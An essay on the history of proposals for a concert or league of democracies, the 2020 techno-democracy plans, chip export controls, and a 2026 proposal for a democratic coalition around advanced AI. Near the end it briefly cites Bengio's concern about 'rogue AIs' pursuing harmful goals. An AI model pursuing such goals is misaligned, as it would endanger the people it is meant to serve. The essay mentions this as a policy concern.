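# The concert of democracies and its revival as a democratic AI alliance

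## The concert of democracies as first proposed, 2004 to 2009

A concert of democracies is a proposed standing institution in which the world's democracies would consult and act jointly on many issues, from security and trade to human rights. American foreign-policy writers developed the idea between 2004 and 2009, but no government founded one. People are discussing the idea again because heads of AI companies asked democracies in 2026 to form a coalition around frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. The tools under discussion include export controls, which are government limits on selling listed goods abroad, in this case advanced chips, the machines that make them, and AI models.

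Writers in the 2000s used the terms for such groups loosely. Senator John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, used "league of democracies" for much the same idea as a concert. An alliance, such as NATO, is a group of states bound by treaty to defend one another. It has a narrower purpose than a concert, and it binds its members more tightly than an informal group such as the G8, whose governments met and coordinated without a treaty or binding votes.

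The proposals grew out of frustration with the United Nations and with the war in Iraq. NATO had fought over Kosovo in 1999 and the United States had invaded Iraq in 2003, both without the UN Security Council's approval. Ivo Daalder, who had served on President Clinton's National Security Council staff, and his frequent co-author James Lindsay set out their proposal in a May 2004 op-ed, *An Alliance of Democracies* (Daalder and Lindsay, 2004). They faulted the UN for treating its members as sovereign equals whatever the character of their governments. Iraq could chair the UN's disarmament conference while ignoring disarmament resolutions. But they also thought the Iraq war had discredited acting alone. They wanted a third course, which they at first called an "Alliance of Democratic States", although it included no pledge of mutual defence.

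### Two designs

Daalder and Lindsay expanded the plan that November in a longer piece, also called *An Alliance of Democracies*, and set it out in full in "Democracies of the World, Unite", an early 2007 article in The American Interest. By then, G. John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter had published a rival plan, with a draft treaty, in *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law* (2006), the final report of the Princeton Project on National Security, a three-year bipartisan study they directed.

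| | Ikenberry and Slaughter | Daalder and Lindsay |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | A state accepts the treaty's obligations | A state passes a test of its record |
| Size | No figure | About sixty states |
| Machinery | None in the draft charter | Secretariat, budget, ministerial meetings, summits |
| Trade | No clause | No tariffs between members |
| Use of force | Two-thirds vote, if Security Council reform fails | A substitute for the UN if it keeps failing; no voting rule |

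Membership in the Princeton design is "selective, but self-selected." A government joins by taking on obligations, and no other government has to certify it as a democracy. The draft charter has six articles.

1. The parties never use military force against one another, and never plan to.
2. They hold multiparty, free and fair elections at regular intervals.
3. They uphold internationally recognised civil and political rights, which an independent judiciary can enforce.
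4. They accept that each state must protect its own citizens from avoidable catastrophe, such as mass murder, ethnic cleansing or deliberate starvation, and that the duty passes to the international community if the state cannot or will not act.
5. They promote liberal democracy as a model of government and a wider understanding of its principles.
6. The treaty leaves intact the parties' rights and duties under the UN Charter and the Security Council's primary responsibility for peace and security.

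Two further amendments are meant for use if Security Council reform fails. Amendment 7 lets two-thirds of the parties approve action under article 4, including military force. Amendment 8 lets the same majority approve action against a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

If the concert had sixty members, which is Daalder and Lindsay's figure, forty votes would authorise a war. No state would hold a veto, so the motion could pass even if the United States voted against it. Because the amendments count parties and not votes cast, an abstention would have the same effect as a no, and twenty-one states together could block a motion. A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, but any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it, so a resolution can fail by fourteen votes to one.

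Ikenberry and Slaughter required members to go to the UN first and turn to the concert only where a veto had blocked action. The reserve amendments are still hard to reconcile with article 6, since the UN Charter forbids force outside self-defence unless the Security Council approves it. Ikenberry and Slaughter replied that NATO's founders had also seen their alliance as a means to the UN Charter's goals, and that an independent commission had judged the Kosovo war legitimate although the Council never approved it. These precedents concern international legitimacy, meaning whether other states accept a decision as rightful even if they took no part in it, and do not settle whether the use of force would be legal. A more practical gap is that no article of the concert's charter makes anyone responsible for checking whether a signatory holds fair elections, or gives anyone the power to expel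 one that stops.

Daalder and Lindsay judged states by their records rather than their promises. Their test in The American Interest required regular, free and fair elections. It also required the law to guarantee political rights (to vote, organise and take part in government) and civil rights (to speak, assemble and worship). Finally, a commitment to both had to be so rooted in society that a return to autocracy was "for all practical purposes unthinkable". In November 2004 they had applied an earlier form of the test using rankings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political freedom, and from the Polity IV project at the University of Maryland. Nearly 60 countries passed. Besides the rich democracies of the OECD, they named Botswana, Brazil, Costa Rica, India, Israel, Mauritius, Peru, the Philippines and South Africa.

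The magazine invited comments, and in its March 2007 follow-up, *Democracies of the World, Unite*, Haig, Primakov and colleagues raised most of the objections that later critics developed. Bruce Jentleson, a political scientist at Duke University, questioned the membership test. He asked what would become of Jordan and Morocco, without which the body would have few or no Arab members, and of Thailand, which he guessed would have qualified until its 2006 coup. Thailand is an awkward case because the third part of the test requires a forecast that a coup is unthinkable. Daalder and Lindsay replied that the European Union had survived its quarrels over membership, and that the fear of losing a club's privileges deters backsliding. Kagan (2008), in *The Case for a League of Democracies*, suggested that the new body borrow the EU's admissions form.

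### The premises and their critics

The case for the concert began with the military and economic capacity of democracies. Daalder and Lindsay wrote in The American Interest that the twenty largest democracies accounted for three-quarters of the world's defence spending, and that twenty-eight of the thirty largest economies were democracies. People in democratic societies earned about $16,000 a year on average, nearly three times as much as people elsewhere. Alexander Haig, a former Supreme Allied Commander of NATO, doubted that this wealth would lead to action. NATO was already a working coalition of democracies whose members agreed about Afghanistan, yet it had just struggled to find another 2,000 to 3,000 troops for the war there.

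Other critics thought the states that a concert would exclude mattered more than its members. In *An Unwanted League* (2008), Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, listed autocracies whose help was useful or necessary: Qatar had overseen talks on Lebanon, Egypt was mediating between Palestinian factions, and no one could settle Iran's nuclear programme without Russia or make progress on Burma without China. Charles Kupchan, in Foreign Affairs' *Minor League, Major Problems* (2008), wanted the democracies to put more effort into partnerships with rising autocracies, including China and Russia. According to Fearon (2009), in *An International Organization for Democracies?*, Kupchan and Stephen Stedman both stressed that the democracies could not solve terrorism, nuclear proliferation or global warming by themselves.

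In *The Case for a Concert of Democracies* (2009), Lindsay answered that neither China nor Russia belonged to NATO, the EU or the OECD, yet nobody called those bodies ineffective for that reason. The comparison works for tasks that members can complete among themselves, such as defending their own territory or running a common market. It works less well for the problems with which he and Daalder had opened their article. One of these was the growth of emissions in China, where a non-member would have to change its conduct. Lindsay could offer only that the concert would "push, persuade, and cajole" outsiders.

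A second premise was that democracies cooperate better than other states. Daalder and Lindsay argued that democracies trust one another because each lives under the rule of law at home, and they cited NATO as proof. In *Is a League of Democracies a Good Idea?*, Carothers (2008) rejected the assumption that democracies share enough interests to work together across a wide range of issues, and recommended case-by-case partnerships. Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico and South Africa all differed deeply with the United States over intervention and trade, and some of Europe's oldest democracies had opposed the war in Iraq. Kishore Mahbubani, a former Singaporean diplomat writing for the Carnegie Council in 2009, argued that democratic solidarity had not driven US policy in the Cold War, since the United States embraced communist China in 1972 instead of siding with India against it.

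Lindsay denied that the concert depended on what he called "the mirage of common interests". He argued that it needed only the democracies' resources and their record of bridging differences. He added that a shared identity could result from membership, because Brazilians, Italians and Indians had never been used to thinking of democracies as a group. In a 2007 reply to his critics, he and Daalder had made the same point about Europe, where close personal ties did not prevent war in 1914 or 1939 and statesmen deliberately built a common identity afterwards. The history is accurate, but the record of cooperation comes mostly from states that were already American allies and faced a common enemy, so it provides little evidence of how India or South Africa would vote.

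The proposal was most radical on legitimacy. Daalder and Lindsay argued that legitimacy belongs to peoples, so a government that does not represent its own people cannot confer it. They rejected the view, held by most states, that a decision gains legitimacy with the number of governments behind it and that the UN, which includes nearly all of them, therefore confers the most. Daalder and Kagan (2007) argued in *America and the Use of Force* that which states support an action matters as much as how many do. Tod Lindberg of the Hoover Institution, in the exchange with Haig and colleagues, applied this reasoning to a unanimous vote of the concert and concluded that neither China's agreement nor its opposition would affect the vote's legitimacy.

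James Traub, who had written a book on the UN, said that Israel would be the concert's only member from the Middle East and that the concert would intervene almost exclusively in countries that did not belong to it. He asked how people in Sudan or Lebanon would receive its soldiers. Yevgeny Primakov, a former prime minister of Russia, said that the body would shut out almost every state with a Muslim population and so divide the world by religion and civilisation.

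The two camps were partly answering different questions. Daalder and Lindsay asked which decisions deserve acceptance, while Traub and Primakov predicted which ones would be accepted. A body that authorises wars needs its decisions to deserve acceptance and to receive it, because it depends on the cooperation of neighbours, local populations and reluctant governments. Lindberg conceded part of this by acknowledging that legitimacy depends partly on what people regard as legitimate.

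The prospect of membership was also supposed to encourage reform. Eastern European governments had reformed to join NATO and the EU, and tariff-free trade within the concert was meant to give other governments a similar reason to democratise. Primakov saw this as an American attempt to export democracy, as in Iraq. Daalder and Lindsay replied that he had confused attraction with compulsion. The strength of the incentive depends on the benefits of membership, which differ between the designs, and the Princeton charter offers no trade benefit. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, kept the incentive but dropped nearly everything else. He proposed an accreditation body whose independent experts would periodically review each member's democratic institutions, much as a rating agency reviews a borrower. It would have no mandate to pronounce on international disputes or approve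 a war.

The last premise was that a concert could restrain the United States. Daalder and Lindsay wrote in 2004 that Americans could dismiss the UN over Iraq because many of them doubted its standing, but that an American president would find it harder to ignore a body of fellow democracies. Ikenberry and Slaughter argued in *Democracies must work in concert* (2008) that if the United States had put the invasion of Iraq to such a body, the opposition of friendly democracies would have carried more weight with American voters than the Security Council's did. At a May 2008 debate reported by IPS, Daalder said that a league would "socialise" American foreign policy. Carothers liked the idea but was not sure that McCain did.

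He had grounds for doubt, because the idea's supporters disagreed about what it was for. Fearon observed that liberal internationalists hoped a league would restrain the United States from another Iraq, while neoconservatives liked the prospect of easier approval for American interventions. Even Daalder, writing with the neoconservative Robert Kagan in 2007, held that the objections of allies "cannot constitute a definitive veto" on American action. They wanted a president to weigh those objections heavily but remain free to override them. Such a concert would make it politically harder for the United States to act alone, but Daalder and Lindsay had promised America's partners a return to binding rules.

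### Would it create a hostile bloc?

Many critics feared that a club of democracies would push the excluded powers together. Traub wrote that China and Russia would view its creation as "a hostile act". He also found it slightly disingenuous to say the concert would merely complement other institutions when it aimed to shape world order. Primakov objected that the concert would leave out both countries, and still thought an improved United Nations was the best option. In Fearon's summary, Kupchan and Stedman thought a league would antagonise China and Russia for no good reason, since it would not help the democracies cooperate more than they already did.

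In their reply to Haig and colleagues, Daalder and Lindsay rejected the idea that governments must choose between working with democracies and working with autocracies, since governments do both all the time. They argued that China would cooperate on climate or finance when that served its interests, whatever groups other states had formed, and they suggested inviting it into the G8 as reassurance. On the prospect of a league of autocracies, they replied that China and Russia already cooperated when it suited them.

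Lindsay repeated these points in *The Case for a Concert of Democracies* and made some concessions. He wrote that China and Russia would certainly denounce the concert, and that any attempt to use it to contain them would destroy it because the other democracies would refuse to follow. Yet he also described its purpose as a global order friendly to democratic principles and "hostile to autocratic ones". The Chinese government could reasonably conclude from this that the concert was aimed at it. More cautiously than any of the early proposals, he advised the members to start with manageable work, such as reforming international institutions and coordinating development aid. He thought they would probably fail if they started with humanitarian intervention, although a large part of the idea's appeal had been that the concert could approve such interventions when the Security Council would not.

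### The Community of Democracies

Both sides could point to an existing body, the Community of Democracies. Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, and Bronisław Geremek, Poland's foreign minister, launched it in June 2000 in Warsaw, where more than 120 countries approved a declaration of democratic principles. Theodore Piccone, who worked on it for over eight years, concluded in *Democracies* (2008) that it had achieved little for the effort put into it. The Community was an early backer of a UN fund for democracy projects, which attracted more than $95 million in donations and pledges. But its steering committee, the Convening Group, stayed silent when soldiers overthrew the governments of member states, and it could not agree on a statement about Zimbabwe.

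Piccone's account of the invitations shows how political interests can override a membership test. For the first meeting, regional bureaus of the US State Department lobbied for favoured governments such as those of Egypt, Kuwait and Qatar. The Convening Group then adopted written criteria, a review every two years and a separate status for observers. Before the 2007 meeting in Mali, it also took advice from an independent panel, which spent eighteen months on the process and concentrated on the forty-odd states that did not clearly qualify. The governments admitted Russia and Egypt as observers against the panel's advice, and gave Iraq full status at American insistence although the panel had judged it unready. The Convening Group did drop seven countries that had become less democratic, including Thailand, Venezuela and Bangladesh.

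Commentators gave different reasons why the Community achieved so little. Daalder and Lindsay blamed its loose admissions. Carothers thought that most democracies were unwilling to join the United States in challenging other countries' sovereignty. David Yang, a former State Department official, blamed the self-appointed Convening Group, which was accountable to no one. Piccone put much of the blame on the Iraq war, which led sceptics to see the Community as a means of imposing democracy by force rather than a group for mutual support. He also reported that India and South Africa, with some help from Mexico and the Philippines, routinely stopped the Convening Group from speaking about particular countries. All four meet Daalder and Lindsay's criteria for membership (three are named, and Mexico qualifies as a member of the OECD), so stricter admission would not have removed this obstacle.

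A different voting rule might have helped. The Community worked by consensus, so one or two members could block it; under the Princeton amendments, they would have been outvoted. But the reluctance was more widespread. Piccone found that Brazil, Indonesia and many African democracies also tended to oppose human-rights resolutions at the UN or abstain. A concert of sixty could outvote India and South Africa but not twenty-one such states, and a war opposed by the largest democracies of the global South would not have gained much legitimacy in the region.

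### McCain's league

McCain took up the idea in a speech at the Hoover Institution in May 2007 and again in *Foreign Affairs* that autumn. His League of Democracies would link more than a hundred countries, which seems closer to the Community of Democracies than to the sixty states with rooted institutions that Daalder and Lindsay had in mind. It would act where the UN had failed, above all in Darfur, and would also fight HIV/AIDS in Africa, open markets to its members and put pressure on Burma, Zimbabwe and Iran. McCain promised a summit of the world's democracies in his first year as president, but Piccone found few details beyond that.

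McCain's support as a Republican candidate changed how people viewed a proposal that had come mainly from Democrats. Kagan reminded European readers that Albright had tried something similar and that Daalder was now advising Barack Obama. The columnist Charles Krauthammer hurt the league's case by saying on television that its hidden agenda was "to essentially kill the U.N.", an aim that McCain disowned. In July 2008 Ikenberry and Slaughter distinguished their concert from McCain's league. They noted that he wanted to expel Russia from the G8, whereas a concert would insist on bringing China in. They now wrote that the world most needed a renewal of its existing institutions, not an exclusive club. By then Daalder, too, was speaking of building on the Community of Democracies.

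Obama won the election that November. By July 2009 Fearon was calling the league "a dead horse" as a major foreign-policy initiative and saying that the new administration would certainly not take it up. He still thought that some organisation of democracies would be viable in the longer run. Eleven years later, the Carnegie Endowment (2020) reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had publicly asked whether it was time for "a new alliance of democracies", and that Joe Biden, then running against President Trump, was also drawn to the idea.

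## The 2020 plan for a group of techno-democracies

By 2020 the democracies were quarrelling over whether to allow equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in their 5G mobile networks. The United States had followed Australia in banning it, and had threatened to withhold intelligence from allies that bought it. Many governments resisted, because no other supplier offered a complete network at a comparable price. Even close allies such as Canada and South Korea were still considering Huawei.

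Jared Cohen of Google's Jigsaw unit and Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, made this dispute the main example in their Foreign Affairs article *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020). They thought the autocracies were better organised. Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia, had agreed to work together on information security, robotics and e-commerce. At the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, some of the same governments had backed standards that make unaccountable surveillance easier. The democracies dealt with each problem separately. The major democracies had acted together over the annexation of Crimea, but only the United States punished Russia for interfering in the 2016 American election.

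### Members and agenda

Cohen and Fontaine proposed an informal group of "techno-democracies", countries with a leading technology sector, an advanced economy and a commitment to liberal democracy. They called the group the T-12 and named twelve founders: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They chose Finland and Sweden for their telecommunications and engineering, and India and Israel for their technology companies with global reach.

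All three conditions are matters of judgement. Daalder and Lindsay had checked their candidates for the concert against published rankings of political freedom, but Cohen and Fontaine offered no measure for any of their conditions and no procedure for removing a member that stopped meeting them.

Cohen and Fontaine took the early G7 as their model. In 1973 George Shultz, the US Treasury Secretary, invited the finance ministers of France, the United Kingdom and West Germany to informal talks in the White House library, and Japan, Italy and Canada joined later. The T-12 would likewise have no large secretariat and no pledge of mutual defence. Leaders or ministers would meet every year and invite business executives to some sessions. Cohen and Fontaine defended such meetings against sceptics by pointing out that commitments made at G8 summits had led to hardened cockpit doors on airliners.

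The first agenda had four parts:

- **Information sharing.** Members would audit supply chains that cross borders, compare their assessments of Chinese 5G equipment and exchange methods for preventing the theft of intellectual property.
- **Standards.** Facial recognition would be the test case. Members would look for rules that let the police use it in investigations or at large events but rule out mass intimidation.
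- **Investment.** They would pay for joint research and perhaps a fund to lend developing countries money for trusted 5G equipment.
- **Policy.** They would align their export controls on surveillance software, and even their immigration rules for technical workers.

The members would later take on more ambitious projects. They would jointly control exports of chip-making equipment and finance a consortium to move chip production out of China and into a T-12 country. They would also design a digital currency platform based on the dollar and agree on how to respond to cyberattacks.

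This last item is the closest the T-12 came to the security role of the older concert. The T-12 would have no part in authorising wars, so it avoided the argument over whether democracies may act in place of the UN Security Council. It also depended less on international legitimacy, because a foreign company that wants to sell in twelve rich markets has a reason to meet their technical standards, whatever its government thinks of the body that wrote them. The drawback of this limited role was a narrower membership, since a poor democracy with fair elections but no technology industry would not qualify.

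### The Netherlands and Taiwan

Cohen and Fontaine wanted about twenty members within five years. They suggested adding Italy, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Taiwan, which would bring the total to twenty. Kenya and Nigeria are hard to describe as advanced economies. The Netherlands is a stranger case, because it met all three conditions in 2020 but was not a founder.

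The omission of the Netherlands matters for the chip controls. Japan, the United States and the Netherlands make 90 percent of the world's chip-making equipment, according to *Common Code* (Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues, 2020), a CNAS report that appeared the same month. The other ten founders of the T-12 therefore make at most 10 percent. In 2020 only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, made the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Even a unanimous T-12 vote to stop selling chip-making equipment to China would not have covered those machines.

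Cohen and Fontaine knew that Dutch firms were among those that dominated the market, and they put both the chip controls and the admission of new members in the later phase. The plan works only if the Dutch join before the controls begin. Otherwise the United States has to bargain with the Dutch government separately, as it was already doing. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government had let an export licence for one of ASML's machines lapse.

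Taiwan matters because it makes the chips themselves. If its factories accept orders from Chinese designers, China can obtain advanced chips without owning the machines that make them. Cohen and Fontaine thought Taiwan would be a useful participant but that its diplomatic status would require some creativity, since most governments do not recognise it as a state. The United States could partly substitute for Taiwanese membership by using its own export rules, which can cover foreign products made with American technology. Those rules give Washington influence over Taiwan's factories without giving Taiwan a say in the decision.

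### The CNAS version

*Common Code* came out of a project that CNAS ran with research institutes in Berlin and Tokyo, and nearly 200 people contributed through workshops, a survey and interviews. Rasser and colleagues called the proposed group a "technology alliance", although it would have no treaty. They proposed ten founding members, dropping Finland, India, Israel and Sweden from the T-12 and adding Italy and the Netherlands. The founders therefore included all three of the main equipment-making countries. The European Union would be an eleventh member without a vote, whereas Cohen and Fontaine had wanted to avoid the complexity of including it.

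India was not among the proposed founders because Indian officials had indicated in informal conversations in March 2020 that their government would not want to be one, in keeping with its tradition of non-alignment. Rasser and colleagues still considered India the logical candidate for later expansion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* describes another obstacle, New Delhi's worry that others are using new technologies to freeze the present order and deny rising powers room to grow. New Delhi could easily see export controls coordinated by a club of rich countries as an example.

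The group would have slightly more administrative structure than the T-12. A small permanent secretariat would organise meetings, temporary working groups would supply expertise, and members would decide by consensus. Consensus had let India and South Africa stop the Community of Democracies from commenting on particular countries, but the rule makes more sense for export controls. A majority of members cannot issue or refuse a Dutch export licence, so the group would need Dutch consent under any voting rule.

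Rasser and colleagues also paid more attention to the cost of controls. They wanted members to protect a clear, narrow list of technologies, starting with chip-making equipment, and to help compensate the companies that lost sales. One way to do this was through a consortium to build chip plants, which cost between $10 billion and $20 billion each. Cohen and Fontaine had described their consortium as a way to move production out of China. Rasser and colleagues were more concerned about how much production took place in Taiwan, where China could disrupt supply through espionage, sabotage or a blockade.

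In January 2021 CNAS's *Networked* applied the same thinking to the Quad, a grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. The paper's recommendations included joint research on the successors to 5G and a shared computing cloud for AI researchers. The larger forum did not materialise. In September 2021 Cohen and Fontaine restated their case for European readers in Le Grand Continent's *Unite technodemocracies* and noted that the techno-democracies still had no body for coordination.

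### Replies to sceptics

Cohen and Fontaine argued that a new international group was needed because none of the existing ones fitted: the G7 left out important technology powers, the G20 included China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, NATO concentrated on European security, and the OECD, with 37 members, was too large. They thought companies would take part because the pandemic was forcing them to rearrange their supply chains anyway, and coordination among governments would make that cheaper.

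They conceded that China and Russia would probably treat the T-12 as a threat, but judged that the democracies would lose more by failing to cooperate. They said members could still work with illiberal states on AI safety or climate technology, within limits. They also conceded that democracies are less like-minded than people suppose, and took this as a reason to experiment with new structures. Their own example of Huawei weakens that argument. Governments disagreed about Huawei because its equipment was cheap and they judged the risk differently. A forum could have changed that only by helping to pay for an alternative, and the proposed 5G fund was for developing countries, not for countries such as Canada.

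Martijn Rasser answered two more objections in *The Case for an Alliance of Techno-Democracies* (2021), written for the Observer Research Foundation in India. He responded to the fear that the United States would dominate by arguing that it depended on others for semiconductors and telecommunications equipment, so every member would have some leverage. In response to fears of a "Tech Cold War", he argued that the American and Chinese technology sectors were already separating because leaders in both countries wanted it. He also argued that China would have less to gain from building a separate system if the countries with most of the world's output and research spending offered a common alternative. This is plausible for technical standards, which China could adopt, but much less so for chip-making equipment, because a country that cannot buy the machines has a strong reason to learn to build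 them.

### A divided internet and democratic surveillance

The strongest outside criticism challenged the idea of dividing technology by political system at all. In *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* (2021), Webster and Sherman noted that the Quad's statements that September omitted the word "global", which all four governments had once used almost automatically when discussing the internet. They argued that two separate sets of networks would mean duplicating very complex supply chains at great expense, and that cyberattacks would still cross between them. Rivals that depend on each other also have a reason not to cripple each other's infrastructure, and separation would weaken that reason. Webster and Sherman thought the new democratic forums might help like-minded countries regroup but could just as easily become "diplomatic busywork".

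*Common Code* rejects total decoupling from China as impractical and counterproductive, and Webster and Sherman accept special scrutiny for research with security implications if other fields stay open, so the two camps disagree about how long the list of restricted technologies should be. Webster and Sherman's argument is therefore stronger against the wider T-12 agenda, with its separate 5G suppliers and digital currency, than against controls on a few machines.

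*Where Are the Techno-Democracies* (Wang, Kaltheuner and Brown, 2022) questioned whether technology from democracies deserves the trust the label implies. They reported that North American companies had helped build China's system of internet censorship, and that the Trump administration had listed some companies involved in Chinese surveillance as "clean" suppliers. The United States had spied on allies, including the German chancellor Angela Merkel. American officials condemned the Chinese-owned app TikTok on privacy grounds. Meanwhile, because Congress had never passed a general privacy law, data brokers openly sold sensitive information about nearly everyone in the country.

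Wang and colleagues did not treat the American and Chinese systems as equivalent. They thought the scale and intrusiveness of Chinese surveillance might be unprecedented in modern history, and they wanted like-minded governments to strengthen export controls together. Human Rights Watch (2023) added that courts, elected representatives and a free press place some limits on American agencies, though it considered those safeguards at risk. Wang and colleagues objected to a membership test based on how a country chooses its government, regardless of what its companies and police do with technology. Cohen and Fontaine had noted one such case, Israel's NSO Group, which sells phone-hacking software to autocracies, but they treated it as a difference for members to discuss within the group, not as a bar to joining.

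Cathryn Clüver Ashbrook, in a chapter for IE University in Madrid, raised further doubts about membership. She wrote that digital governance in India and, more recently, Israel had illiberal tendencies, and that it was unclear how to measure how democratic a candidate was. She also explained that governments had not taken up the T-12 because they saw the threat from China differently and depended on its market to different degrees, their companies competed with one another, and some feared "further antagonizing China". She expected a patchwork of smaller arrangements instead.

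### What governments built instead

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council was the most substantial of these arrangements. It met six times between September 2021 and April 2024. The European Commission's (2024) list of results includes an early warning system for disruptions in chip supply, a common vision for 6G networks and a dialogue between the two sides' AI safety bodies. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy* concluded that the council had mostly failed to produce groundbreaking results, although it had built useful working relationships between officials.

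Those relationships depended on both governments wanting to meet. After Donald Trump returned to office, the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* predicted that Washington would probably ignore the council without abolishing it. By May 2025 the council was dormant, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Can Still Seek Export Control Cooperation With US Despite Dormant TTC* (2025). Tariffs have since taken up much of the transatlantic agenda. In June 2026 the EU adopted two regulations to carry out its side of a 2025 tariff deal, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026).

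The Quad's technology principles of September 2021 led to modest projects, including support for a 5G network in Palau that uses interchangeable parts from different suppliers. In July 2025 the Quad's foreign ministers turned to critical minerals. The first Summit for Democracy, which President Biden hosted in December 2021, produced an initiative on export controls and human rights. In March 2023 about two dozen governments endorsed the initiative's code of conduct, promising to consider human rights when they license exports of surveillance technology. Cohen and Fontaine had made this one of the T-12's first tasks. But the code is voluntary, and Israel, where NSO Group is based, did not endorse it at the launch.

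The controls on chip-making equipment went furthest, and countries agreed them without a standing forum. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and pressed Japan and the Netherlands, the other two main equipment suppliers, to follow. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. In September the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. Neither country's rules named China. The three countries were involved because their companies made the machines, and none had to be certified as a democracy.

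National regulations also stay in force when ministers stop meeting. The Trade and Technology Council last met in April 2024. The Dutch government extended its export licensing to older immersion lithography machines that September, and to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

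## The argument for a coalition of democracies around advanced AI

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed building on those export controls with a global coalition of democracies that would share the means of making advanced AI among its members and deny them to adversaries. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Richard Fontaine, who had co-written the T-12 plan, commented on a draft.

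The coalition would do six things.

1. Members freely share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and work together to keep both from adversaries. Amodei wants the United States to tighten its controls and its allies to match them.
2. They coordinate their rules on AI's risks, so that a company can comply with compatible standards in every member country. Police and intelligence agencies jointly track misuse, such as terrorists' attempts to build biological weapons.
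3. They use trade and regulation to spread AI's benefits. If members harmonised their approval of medicines, for example, drugs developed with AI could reach patients sooner.
4. They defend one another with AI and against adversaries' AI. Together they make sure they have enough cyberdefences, drones and classified computing capacity.
5. They reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it at home.
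6. They coordinate economic support if AI destroys jobs, because an employment crisis in one country can spread to others.

The coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and then admit less aligned countries willing to meet its standards in return for the benefits. Ideally the whole world would join. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei calls the six items principles and operating goals, and offers no treaty text, voting rule or procedure for expelling a member. The mutual defence clause goes further than anything in the T-12 plan, and would make the coalition an alliance if members wrote it into a treaty.

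Amodei has a commercial stake. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing in the same month, as The Decoder noted in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and its shares now trade publicly. Chip controls hold back Chinese developers whose cheaper models compete with Claude. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to a later Amodei essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. But Amodei also wants mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models, both of which would apply to Anthropic. His stake is a good reason to check his premises, but it doesn't make them false.

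The idea had appeared before in other forms. Yoshua Bengio (2023), one of the founders of modern AI research, proposed in the *Journal of Democracy* article *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that a group of democracies fund a network of independent nonprofit laboratories. Their only mission would be to build AI that could defend humanity against "rogue AIs", meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals. He wanted to link the network to the United Nations and set rules forbidding the laboratories to seek military or economic dominance, which he thought would start an arms race.

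Amodei took nearly the opposite view of dominance in "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024). He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would scale up AI quickly, block adversaries' access to chips and use AI to gain "robust military superiority", while offering AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic repeated that democracies must lead in AI and govern its supply chain. The 2026 proposal keeps the chip controls and the offer of benefits, adds shared safety rules and safeguards against repression, and doesn't mention scaling quickly.

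### AI as the main source of national power

Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of national military and economic power. He imagines a data centre that holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. He writes that a country even three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

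Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, called this kind of claim more asserted than demonstrated. He asked which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asked why manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics would stop mattering once models become good enough. Ten million simulated engineers can design a drone, but somebody still has to make the motors and batteries. Better technology also doesn't always win wars. The United States had far better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and it lost both wars.

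Amodei partly answers this by including drones and AI-driven manufacturing in his list for mutual defence, so he evidently doesn't think models are enough by themselves. His evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, where software does the damage without a factory. He cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking, he says, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

A weaker version of the premise would still justify a good deal of cooperation. Bauschard himself accepts that democracies need enough AI capability to deter aggression, and that the United States cannot stop while China continues. But the weaker version doesn't support Amodei's 2024 hope that rivals would eventually give up competing because they could not fight a superior foe. That would require the democracies' AI to outweigh China's factories as well as its models.

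### Permanent repression

The second premise is that governments could use AI to repress their own citizens. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an unlawful order. Amodei fears that a fully automated drone army would not refuse. Surveillance systems could also infer the most private details of every citizen's life from information already widely available. A government with both might never lose power. He concludes that the world's most powerful nations should be democracies, or that there should at least be strong protections "against AI-driven repression".

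Bengio also argued that autocracies are more likely to make unsafe decisions about powerful AI. In his view, leaders without checks and balances tend to act too confidently on mistaken beliefs, and they care more about keeping power than about risks to everyone else.

The main objection is that a democracy can also abuse the power of advanced AI, or stop being a democracy. A critic in Current Affairs accused Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm an American government that had just invaded another country. Bengio argued more generally that if one democratic country controlled the most advanced AI and its democracy failed, all of humanity could be in danger.

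In the fourth part of his essay, Amodei proposes that courts or a legal panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that governments should never use such weapons against their own people. He would stop American agencies from buying bulk personal data that companies have collected. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI advice as good as the government's. Coalition members would need similar safeguards. By that standard, the United States would have to change its laws before it qualified, since Amodei describes the data purchases as legal today.

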